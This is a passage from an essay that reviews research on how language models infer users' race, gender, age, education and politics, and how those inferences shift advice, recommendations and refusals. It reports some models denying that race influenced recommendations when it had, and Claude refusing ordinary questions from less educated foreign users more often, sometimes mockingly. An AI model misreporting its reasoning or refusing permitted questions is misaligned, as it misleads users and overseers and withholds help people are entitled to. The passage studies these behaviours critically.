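| Natural conversations | .58–.72 | .70–.72 |

A probe that almost perfectly detects a user's lack of money from the statement "I don't have much money" is close to useless on ordinary chats. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a trait the user states and one the model infers can produce quite different patterns in the model's activations.

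Part of the gap may exist because the first set of probes, trained on only one sentence pattern and a hundred tasks, learned the pattern. The second set also did fairly well on explicit cues, which suggests that the two kinds of trace overlap. For natural conversations, the probes were scored against the model's own multiple-choice answers, so a low score means that a probe's answers often differed from the model's, not that they were wrong about the user.

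Whatever its cause, this result limits what we can conclude from Neplenbroek's figures. Those probes also learned from stated identities, so we can't assume that a real chat that mentions miso soup once would produce anything like 98.8%.

### What a model's answers give away

Choi and colleagues infer a model's assumptions about a user from its behavior and call these assumptions revealed beliefs. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

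Researchers wrote prompts that disclosed the values of 80 user attributes, such as how often someone exercises, and kept the prompts where the model's answers clearly relied on that information. They then trained a copy of the model to read the activations and answer questions about them in words. This "decoder" could answer questions about attributes that weren't in its training data, which a probe can't do.

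On PRISM's real chats, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief about it 73% of the time. Because the model is often wrong about users' traits, a probe trained on their true traits may miss what the model has assumed.

Asking worked much worse on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which named the user's gender correctly in 26% of chats when it could answer freely and in 6% when it had to choose from a list. Those scores are too low for the answers to be the model's best guesses. The decoder got 47%, which is still poor but suggests that the model had picked up more than its answers showed.

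Two versions of the decoder read traits about equally well, one from the activations at a single middle layer and the other from those at every layer. The researchers then altered the activations until each version's output changed to a different trait. The model's answers changed to match when they used the every-layer version, but mostly didn't when they used the single-layer version. A decoder's accuracy in reading a trait therefore doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

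### From the activations to the recommendations

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) measured the link between activations and answers in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations on the same subjects, one with cues such as slang or a Kwanzaa celebration and one without. Both ended by asking for five films. The more a cue changed the activations at certain layers, the more it tended to change which films the model named. The correlation reached .87 for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B and was weak wherever the films barely changed.

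Cues that suggested a white user had no significant effect on the films in any of the five models, and cues that suggested an adult had no significant effect in three. The models may already treat users as white adults by default, so that these cues changed nothing. The cues may also have been less distinctive than the others.

Two cues together, such as one for race and one for age, changed the films 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. Some of the shortfall may arise because almost any rewording changes a few of the films, and adding the two separate effects counts that background change twice.

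Yan and colleagues also tried to remove the direction linked to a cue. In Qwen3 8B, this moved the recommendations between 2.5 and 9.2 times as far as telling the model to ignore demographics. In Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes moved them the wrong way. Removing one trait often affected the other. Of eighteen attempts in three models, seven significantly reduced stereotyped film recommendations for the chosen trait, and only three of those had no effect on the other trait.

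### User or words?

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an inference about the user from a response to the subject of the conversation. A model that recommends a film about Black history after a user mentions Kwanzaa may have inferred the user's race or may just be staying on topic.

Probes have the same difficulty. In a talk on the dashboard, Viegas (2024), one of its designers, gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" A probe classifies this user as wealthy, but it may be responding only to the name of the car. Steering helps a little by showing that changing a direction changes the answers, but the direction could still represent expensive things rather than rich people. A better test would attribute the same words to someone else, for example by having the user quote a neighbour who owns the car. If the probe still classifies the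 user as wealthy, it is tracking words.

Probes are also limited to the categories they were trained on. Chen and colleagues dropped "non-binary" because the generated conversations conflated it with sexual orientation, so their dashboard could not show it. No probe described here is trained to detect "retired nurse who plays down her symptoms", the group that matters most for the Yorkshire user's question.

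### Larger models

Reading activations requires access to them, so most of this work uses open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. Developers can also read the activations of their own larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They did not tell the first copy to look for facts about users, but its descriptions included traits such as gender and occupation. Its descriptions also contained many false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims.

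The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before that word appeared, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the error. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. Faint signs of a foreign writer predicted a foreign reply in those examples, but they are not a good reason to answer Claude's users in another language.

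Outsiders can still test large models by changing who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with real names in *user awareness in frontier models* (2026). They supplied 280 identities as user email addresses, which some coding tools already give the model, and kept the tasks the same. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. In a follow-up, 22 of 24 models from six families were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users.

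The effects are small, but they come from a reference class with one member. A class this narrow is normally useless under Reichenbach's approach because it has no statistics. However, a model may have read thousands of pages about a famous person.

The models seldom mentioned any of this. In the main experiment, Claude referred to who the user was in fewer than 1% of its reasoning traces. The newest GPT and Claude models in the follow-up did so in under 3%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. The same Gemini model never mentioned geography in Wong's headache test, so even a model that often comments on a user's name may leave out a guess about where the user lives.

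## Experiments that signal the same group in different ways

If a model answers according to the group it thinks a user belongs to, its answer shouldn't depend much on how the user reveals the group. Researchers can check this by keeping the question and the intended group fixed and changing only the cue. Suppose the question is whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss, and the intended group is Black men. The cue could be a message written in African American English, a stored note that the user's name is Tyrone, a stored note that he is a Black male, or a real chat between a Black man and an assistant, placed before the question.

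*Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared these four kinds of cue in about 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for advice, requiring a yes or no for health and legal questions and a number for salary questions.

The names came from three published lists, each with fifty names for every combination of race and gender. The chat histories came from two collections, including PRISM, whose contributors had described themselves. For the dialect cue, GPT-5 nano translated the questions into the dialect, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two. There was no matching White dialect, so the comparison was the plain question in standard English.

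### How far the cues agree

For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. This gave a list of shifts for each cue, and they measured the correlation between pairs of lists. A correlation of 1 means that two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in the same proportions.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
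| Same group, names from different lists | .99 |
| Same group, chats from different collections | .92 |
| Same group, names and explicit statements | .84 |
| Same group, chats and other kinds of cue | about .70 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | .49 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue overall | .66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | .98 |

The main result, in the last two rows, is that changing the kind of cue altered the pattern of answers much more than changing the user's race did.

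A model that responded only to race would not produce the correlation of .98. Suppose a model says yes to 80% of Black users and 60% of White users on one question, and the reverse on another. Without a cue, it puts a weight of .2 on the user being Black. A Black name that raises the weight to .5 raises the probability of a yes by six percentage points on the first question and lowers it by six on the second. A White name that lowers the weight to .1 lowers the probability by two points on the first question and raises it by two on the second. The shifts from the two names therefore have a correlation of −1. If the model already treated every user as White, a White name would change nothing and the correlation would be about zero.

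A correlation of .98 therefore needs something that the Black and White versions share, such as a stored note or a long earlier chat. Some of the agreement also arises because both lists subtract the same baseline, so any chance error in the baseline affects both.

Chance may also explain part of dialect's low score. Each question had only one dialect version, so the dialect average for a question comes from three answers for the open models and one for GPT-5.2, while the average for Black names from a single list covers a hundred names. Noise in the dialect answers would lower their correlation with everything else, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

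### When the gap changes direction

Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users, for every cue in each of nine combinations of model and subject. A ratio of 1 means parity. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from .959 to 1.024 depending on the cue, so a researcher who tried only one cue could report that the model favours White users by 4% or Black users by 2%.

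Two of the eight reversals are marginal because the ratio on one side was within 0.1% of parity. No ratio was more than 8% from parity. Still, 23 of the 71 conclusions someone could draw from a single cue disagreed with what most cues showed for the same model and subject.

By comparison, the choice of cue had a large effect on the answers. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 five times on a sample of the questions. Depending on the cue, its rate of favourable legal answers ranged from 27% to 38%, and its average salary recommendation ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000. Repeating the same prompts changed these averages far less.

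### Cue strength

One explanation is that some cues hardly suggest the group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by asking each model to label the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model labelled the user as Black when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
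| Names, three lists | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Chat history, two collections | 0.1–2% | 0% | 0.2% |

These figures understate what a model may have inferred. A model that had raised its estimate of the chance that a user was Black from 10% to 45% would still answer "White". But chat histories seem to have given the models almost no information about race, so an experiment that uses them to measure racial bias may be measuring something else.

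Cues can be weak for human readers too. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of bias from indirect cues, asked people which group each of 140 candidate cues suggested. Only 60 passed, and none of those were for race, so the test had to leave race out.

Weak cues can't explain everything, however. In the worked example, a weaker Black cue would shrink every shift by the same proportion, leaving the correlation at 1. Differences in cue strength could lower it to .66 only if noise obscured the smaller shifts, or if the model detected the cue on some questions but not others.

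### What else comes with a cue

The other explanation is that each cue introduces wording unrelated to the group. Without a cue, the average question was about 42 words, at a US sixth-grade reading level. Adding a chat history lengthened the prompt to 182 or 288 words, raised the reading level by about five grades and added a good deal of polite text from the assistant. Using dialect did not change the length but lowered the reading level by about two thirds of a grade.

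Tonneau and colleagues estimated how Llama's answers to the same question varied with the race they meant to suggest, the race the model named when asked, and the reading level. In health advice, the model said yes about 5 percentage points more often to users it had labelled Black than to those it had labelled White. The difference by intended race was only 0.4 points. Each extra grade of reading level lowered the chance of a yes by 1.25 points. A chat history adds five grades, which would lower the chance by about six points, more than the difference for either measure of race.

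The apparent effect of reading level here may come from length, tone or subject, because a chat history changes all of them together. The effect also differs between models. Llama gave fewer favourable legal answers when the text was harder, while OLMo gave more. The race GPT-5.2 named for a user had no detectable effect on its health or legal advice, but the model recommended salaries about $1,240 higher for users it labelled Black.

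A further analysis of the dialect prompts alone found that reading level mattered in eight of nine cases, and inferred race mattered in three of the six cases where the researchers could estimate it. They conclude that dialect affects responses partly through its form and partly as a signal of race. This evidence is weaker because the analysis compares different questions, and a question about a complicated job may be both harder to read and about a higher salary.

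Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences more cleanly in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They asked models to estimate job candidates' salaries from CVs with the same work history, and changed the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". The words associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role tested, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four.

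### Six cues in seven models

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) collected about 10.5 million responses from seven models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o mini. Their 1,666 questions covered personal advice, the truth of medical claims, writing about political issues, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The users varied by race, gender or age.

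Names and explicit statements appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The other two cues were chats written by people and chats written by language models, and there was no dialect cue.

Weeber and colleagues found correlations of .91 to .96 between cues, but they correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts from a baseline. This may be why their figures are higher than the .66 that Tonneau and colleagues found. An invented example with four questions shows how much the choice matters. Each entry is the chance of a yes.

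| Question | No cue | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .10 | .15 | .05 |
| 2 | .40 | .35 | .45 |
| 3 | .70 | .75 | .65 |
| 4 | .90 | .85 | .95 |

Both cues leave the questions in the same order, so the rank correlation that Weeber and colleagues used would be 1. But when cue A raises an answer, cue B lowers it by the same amount, so the correlation between their shifts is −1. Models advise seeing a doctor more often for chest pain than for a mild cold, whoever is asking, and such differences between questions dominate a correlation between answers. The correlations for salary advice were above .98, probably because some jobs pay much more than others.

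Conclusions about groups varied much more. Of the 24 combinations of task and trait in which the groups could differ, Weeber and colleagues found significant differences in 20 when users stated their group, 9 with human chats and only 1 with a name in the system prompt. Another cue produced exactly the same differences between groups in only two of the nine cases with human chats.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats "I am Black" as a request to take race into account. That reading is reasonable, since people seldom mention their race before asking about weight loss unless they think it matters. They also conclude that models don't connect a chat history to the group that an explicit statement names, which fits the earlier finding that probes trained on explicit cues fail on natural conversations.

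Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that two open models tended to refuse more often when users said they belonged to a group, and less often when users wrote in that group's dialect.

Small gaps like these need to be compared with how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this for 24 model configurations that assessed patients in pain. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference between groups, so using a name instead of an explicit label did not reveal a hidden bias in that task. Young and Matthews could rule out all but small differences in how severe the models judged the pain to be, but were less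 sure about decisions to prescribe opioids.

### Applying the no-reversal test

If a cue affects an answer only by changing the weights on two groups, a weaker cue can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse it. Weeber and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this, with the user's own statement as the strong cue and the human chat history as the weak one. In twelve comparisons between two groups on the same task, both cues produced a significant gap. The chat history gave a smaller gap in the same direction in seven of these, as expected, but reversed the gap in the other five.

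| Comparison | Gap when the user states the group | Gap with a human chat history |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to seek medical care, Black minus White | +8.9 points | +1.3 points |
| Advice to seek medical care, ages 35–54 minus 18–34 | +4.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, White minus Black | +4.0 points | −1.2 points |
| Recommended salary, ages 55 and over minus 35–54 | +$2,155 | −$666 |

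Four of the five reversals came from the Reddit quarrels. An average over many questions can change sign without breaking the rule. That is less likely here because Weeber and colleagues put the same chats before every question, but it is still possible because a long post about a family quarrel also reveals a lot about its author.

A more serious weakness is that each group had only five chats, and their topics weren't matched across groups. If one of the five chats for White users happened to be about a bitter divorce, it could change how the model judged every quarrel that followed. The reversal would then be real, but caused by the topic of that chat rather than by race.

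There is good evidence that conversation topics have this kind of effect. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added advice questions to the end of more than 34,000 real chats. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the furthest-apart groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations after two individual chats could differ by up to $20,000. Talk of luxury travel raised them, while talk of budgets or looking for a job lowered them.

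Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to pairs of users. When both users had chatted about the same topic, the recommendations differed by $1,494 on average if the users were from the same group and by $1,508 if they were from different groups. When the users had chatted about different topics, the average differences were $1,678 and $1,681. Being from different groups therefore added at most $14 to the average difference, while chatting about different topics added at least $173.

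The wording and subject of the prompt therefore explain much of what looks like a response to the user's group. These effects can still harm groups. Younger people talk to assistants more about looking for work, so they get slightly lower salary recommendations even if the model has inferred nothing about their age. The topic acts as a proxy for age, much as smoking did for sex in the insurance example.

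The health results are the best evidence in these experiments for a stable group effect, because the gaps shrank with the weaker cue but kept their direction. But the effect of age depended heavily on the cue. People who stated an age of 55 or over were told to seek care 13 points more often than those who stated an age under 35. The difference was too small to detect with chats written by people, and it reversed with chats written by language models. The retired nurse would probably do better to state that she is 74 than to rely on the model to infer her age from her messages.

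### Do a dialect and a name pick out the same people?

These results could also mean that the cues signal different groups. Tonneau and colleagues note that not all Black people speak African American English, and Keita and colleagues point out that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. "Black Americans" and "Black Americans who write to an assistant in dialect" are different reference classes. A model that responds differently to the two cues may be using the narrower class, as Reichenbach advised. Someone who writes "no strength in me legs" is probably older than the average person with a Yorkshire address, so the dialect and the address could sensibly lead to different advice.

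This reading explains why experiments that use different cues might produce different results about "race" without any of them being wrong. It justifies the answers less well, because correctly identifying a narrower group is no reason to change the answer if that group needs the same one as the broader group. A doctor had checked that the right advice on the health questions didn't depend on the user's demographics, and whether a New Hampshire employer must pay overtime doesn't depend on an employee's dialect.

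The results for names also count against the idea that the models sort users into narrower groups. One list of Black names includes Byron and Wanda, and another includes Jamarion and Xzavion. The two lists probably suggest people of different ages and backgrounds, so if the models sorted users that finely, each list should have affected the answers to different questions. Instead, the shifts the two lists produced correlated at .99. Averaging over a hundred names could hide some of the sorting, though, and the argument doesn't apply to dialect, which had the lowest correlations.

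A further experiment could separate the two readings for dialect by having the user write in standard English but mention speaking African American English at home. If the answers matched those to the dialect prompts, the model would probably be responding to the narrower group. If they stayed close to the answers for standard English without that mention, it would be responding to the spelling and grammar. Neither Tonneau and colleagues nor Weeber and colleagues included this condition.

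## Experiments that compare the answers given to different groups

Researchers test whether a model treats one group worse than another by keeping the request and the kind of cue the same and changing only the group. This method, called the paired-prompt audit, comes from studies of hiring in which economists answered job advertisements with similar résumés under names that suggested different races, and counted how many of each got a reply.

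Researchers have tested landlords in much the same way. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which one speaker rang the same landlords in standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly White areas, the speaker got many more appointments when using standard American English. In a recent test in Toronto, the rate of positive replies was nearly twelve percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White ones.

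Hiring studies have to vary the résumés and compare averages, because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. An auditor can send a model exactly the same request under both names, in separate conversations, as often as necessary. But the results are harder to judge, because two pieces of advice can differ without either being worse, whereas a reply from an employer is plainly better than silence.

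### Dialect, jobs and verdicts

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from linguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each tweet in a prompt about what a person who says this "tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

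The five words GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, its top five words were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant".

The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases with dialect tweets and 62.1% with standard ones. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with dialect tweets and 22.8% with standard ones.

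Training on human feedback seemed to improve only the words that models associated with the named group. On a scale from −2 to 2, the rating of the top words for African Americans rose from −0.2 in GPT-3, which had not been trained this way, to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, which had. The rating for the dialect went from −1.1 to −1.0.

A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of guilt, so a sensible juror would decline to answer. The design doesn't allow for that, because it compares the probabilities of two verdicts however unlikely both are. It also tests judgements about a third person rather than the user. A model might associate the retired nurse's dialect with a lack of education and still give her the right advice about her symptoms.

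Two studies from 2026 repeated the dialect tests, though not on the leading assistants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. The models rated the dialect versions worse, and the gap grew when they were shown both versions together. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants sets up the same kind of side-by-side comparison, but a chat assistant usually deals with one user at a time.

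Kondapally and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues found less when the prompt named African Americans. These results may be compatible, because a model can learn to speak well of a group of people and still be more likely to call a tweet unsophisticated when the prompt names their dialect.

Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, and asked what the speaker would be like as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. They scored each adjective by

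*q* = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard American English)

with an adjustment for the length of the word. A *q* of zero means that the dialect made no difference. For negative adjectives, the average was +.154 for African American English, +.123 for Nigerian Pidgin and −.167 for Nigerian Standard English. Negative words were therefore about 17% more probable for the first, 13% more probable for the second and 15% less probable for the third. The two Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality, so the models can't have been responding to nationality alone.

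These averages are only modestly larger than the differences that appeared when the sentence said the person liked red or liked blue. The individual words are better evidence of a stereotype. Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign" for a neighbour and made "corrupt" 68% more probable for a tenant. But it also made both "loud" and "quiet" about 40% more probable for a roommate, which no coherent stereotype would explain.

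One possible reason models judge some language varieties more negatively is that they predict unfamiliar text badly. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of .92 between how poorly the models predicted each variety and how negatively they judged it. That correlation is based on only four data points, one for each variety, and one at least as strong would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The direction of bias can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a hiring audit of open models, reports that inclusive wording in a job advertisement favoured non-White applicants in some cases, while coded language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage.

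### Worse answers for less educated users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 of them from science exams. In one test they varied only education and country, keeping the hobbies the same and the wording very similar within each country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model got right.

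| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, little education | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, little education | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the American user had little education and by 25.5 points when the Iranian user did. An audit that varied only the country of educated users, or only the education of American users, would have missed most of the problem.

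Llama's results look equally bad, but something about the wording of the biographies probably lowered its accuracy, whoever the user was. Its accuracy fell after every biography, and was lower for the educated American than for the uneducated one. It didn't fall at all when the researchers used a second set of biographies, adapted from those of real doctoral students. GPT-4 shows no significant differences in the table, though in another test its accuracy was two or three points lower for less educated users.

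Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. It wouldn't tell one user, supposedly a Russian villager, when ovulation usually occurs, because the question was unrelated to fishing, old cars and folk music.

Some of these replies suggest a different mistake, in which the model writes as the user instead of to the user. When asked about inflation, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." A biography followed by a bare question can look like the start of a story, and a model trained to continue text may supply what that character would say. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also concede that their generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

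Haq and Saldías followed this up in 2026 with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, but they varied race and nationality, so they didn't retest the effect of education. All their users who stated an identity were male sales executives who wanted the model to complete a sentence from Wikipedia. Users who made the request in dialect instead of stating an identity got fewer refusals and answers slightly closer to the original text, but their answers on politics and religion were more negative.

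### Recommendations and the default user

Many requests have no correct answer to score. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, sending each model 8,600 requests on each subject. Some users stated their race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, some wrote in a dialect and some gave no cue. The researchers used government statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place belonged to the user's race.

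Stating a race changed the recommendations a lot, mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little effect. The default recommendations already resembled those given to White users, so a White user could get much the same list without saying anything about race, while other users had to reveal more to get a list that suited them.

The researchers also asked each model whether race had influenced its choices. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

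| Model | No cue to race | Model denied using race | Model admitted using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The admissions carry some information, since the percentages are much higher in those cases. But the denials were often wrong. Even when Gemini denied using race, the Black share was more than 1.5 times what it was without a cue, so a user can't rely on asking the model afterwards.

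Kantharuban and colleagues argue that someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" is asking the model to take race into account, while someone who mentions a hobby is not. But even the first user may get poor recommendations. When users stated that they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended a few well-known neighbourhoods that were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities in the test.

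Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, looked for a similar effect of politics in ChatGPT with GPT-4o. They invented one user with typical Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, one with typical Democratic views, and one who expressed none. They never named a party. ChatGPT received the views either as custom instructions, which the user writes, or through its memory, which it builds from conversations. Each user then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

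The answers matched the politics implied by each user's stated views. The Republican user's answers said more about "economy" and "local" matters, and the Democratic user's said more about "democracy" and "global" ones. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers as the number of words they shared divided by the number of distinct words across both. The user with no stated views got answers most like those of the Democratic user with custom instructions, so ChatGPT's default seems to lean Democratic.

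The comparison between memory and custom instructions is less certain. The researchers repeated the statements to ChatGPT ten times, but it saved nothing, so they discussed the subjects with it until it saved memories. One saved memory described the user's reasons for supporting abortion rights and a wish for better education about them, while the custom instruction on the same subject was a single sentence.

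### Inferring a trait without acting on it

Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced. An informal series on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI, started with small open models and later tested leading models from 2026. The earlier post, *What gives you away*, changed one feature at a time in 48 ordinary messages and used linear probes to measure how each change affected Llama 3.2 3B's inferences about the user. Adding an emoji changed the inferred gender from male to female in 15% of messages. More complex grammar raised the inferred level of education, while switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect.

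The probe gave a neutral message a 94% chance of having a male author. "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, while "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. In log-odds, the scale on which Bayesian evidence adds up, both phrases shifted the estimate by 2.75, in opposite directions. The mother's statement was too weak to overcome the male default. Some of that default may come from the probe rather than the model, but when asked directly for the user's gender after a neutral message, the model still answered "male" 78% of the time.

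In one demonstration, a user asked how to stay calm on a turbulent flight. Adding an emoji made the model infer that the user was a woman and write more about anxiety and reassurance. When the author steered the model's inference back to male but kept the emoji, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is direct evidence that the inferred gender affected the answer, but it comes from a single example.

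A follow-up found that such inferences changed the advice given by three small models, and that steering towards higher social class raised salary recommendations by 141%. The author then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

These models still contained stereotypes. When asked to invent a life for a character from a name alone, they gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models' answers assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

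In another test, one user talked about Aspen and boarding school, and another about double shifts and a hard-to-heat flat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini advised about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second, a difference of about 2%. When asked afterwards what each user already earned, it guessed $800,000 to $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern, while GPT wouldn't give a figure but mentioned the same cues.

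A request for book suggestions with a smiley and two exclamation marks got more romance, while a blunt one got more science fiction and thrillers. When users asked about travel, those who seemed to be women were told more about safety and wellness, and those who seemed to be men were told more about surfing and nightlife.

The author guesses that post-training left the models' associations in place but changed when they influence an answer. On this view, models avoid using a trait where doing so would look like discrimination, as with pay or medical advice, and use it where doing so looks like a matter of taste.

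The salary result has a simpler explanation. A user's present income is weak evidence of what a particular job pays, so a model that considered only relevance would also give both users the same advice. A smiley may likewise be evidence of a taste for light reading, whatever the user's gender, and the author admits that the test can't separate this taste from gender. A better test would use a trait that is both sensitive and relevant, such as sex in a question about abdominal pain. Models will use the trait if they look for relevance but ignore it if they avoid sensitive traits.

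The tests were also small. The author asked about chest symptoms under at least six names, and none of the 40 responses told the user that it was probably nothing. This suggests that the overall rate of dismissal is low, but each name got only about seven responses on average. A model that dismissed the symptoms a third of the time under one name would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in seven responses. A small salary gap would be just as easy to miss. Tonneau and colleagues needed a very large number of prompts to find the small gap in GPT-5.2's salary answers.

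Other evidence doesn't fit the proposed boundary. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that commercial models refuse to answer "as a woman, what career can I do?" yet let traits they infer from context affect their career recommendations. This is what we would expect from a model that had only learned to avoid an explicit phrase, since a rule against using gender in career advice would have to cover both cases.

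In their study of famous users, Zhong and colleagues at the research group Transluce found differences that neither taste nor relevance could justify. They gave each well-known AI figure a "twin" with the same employer and an ordinary name, to separate the effect of the name from that of the employer. Grading out of ten, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same text 0.11 points less when a famous AI figure asked. The twins' grades also fell, but by less.

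Individual names had larger effects on borderline requests, those that might or might not be harmful. Claude Sonnet 5 was 7.3 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of Amanda Askell than of an ordinary user, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist who often criticises language models. The ranking of names differed in GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

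Several pilot tasks, mostly ones with clear-cut answers, showed no effect, and the researchers expanded only the tasks that showed one. Their results therefore probably overstate how often identity matters. They also suggest that identity matters most when the model has to use judgment. Giving the model detailed marking criteria closed the gap in grades for three of the four sets the researchers tried.

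### Tailoring or stereotyping

A paired-prompt audit measures the gap between two groups, but it can't show by itself whether the gap is a mistake. For that, we need to know how far the right answers differ:

error in the gap = observed gap − gap the facts justify

In a woman of childbearing age, sudden pain low in the abdomen can mean an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Suppose that 90% of the women in a set of test cases need to go to hospital at once, compared with 60% of the men, so the justified gap is 30 percentage points. An auditor who treats every gap as bias would pass a model that sends 75% of each group. Yet at least 15 in every hundred women would stay at home when they needed a hospital, and at least 15 in every hundred men would go unnecessarily.

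This justifies using the user's sex, but not guessing it from an emoji. A model can ask whether the user could be pregnant. The answer is a better guide than sex because it is also right for a transgender man who could be pregnant and for a woman who couldn't, such as the 74-year-old retired nurse. If the user doesn't reply, a small chance of pregnancy may still justify recommending the hospital.

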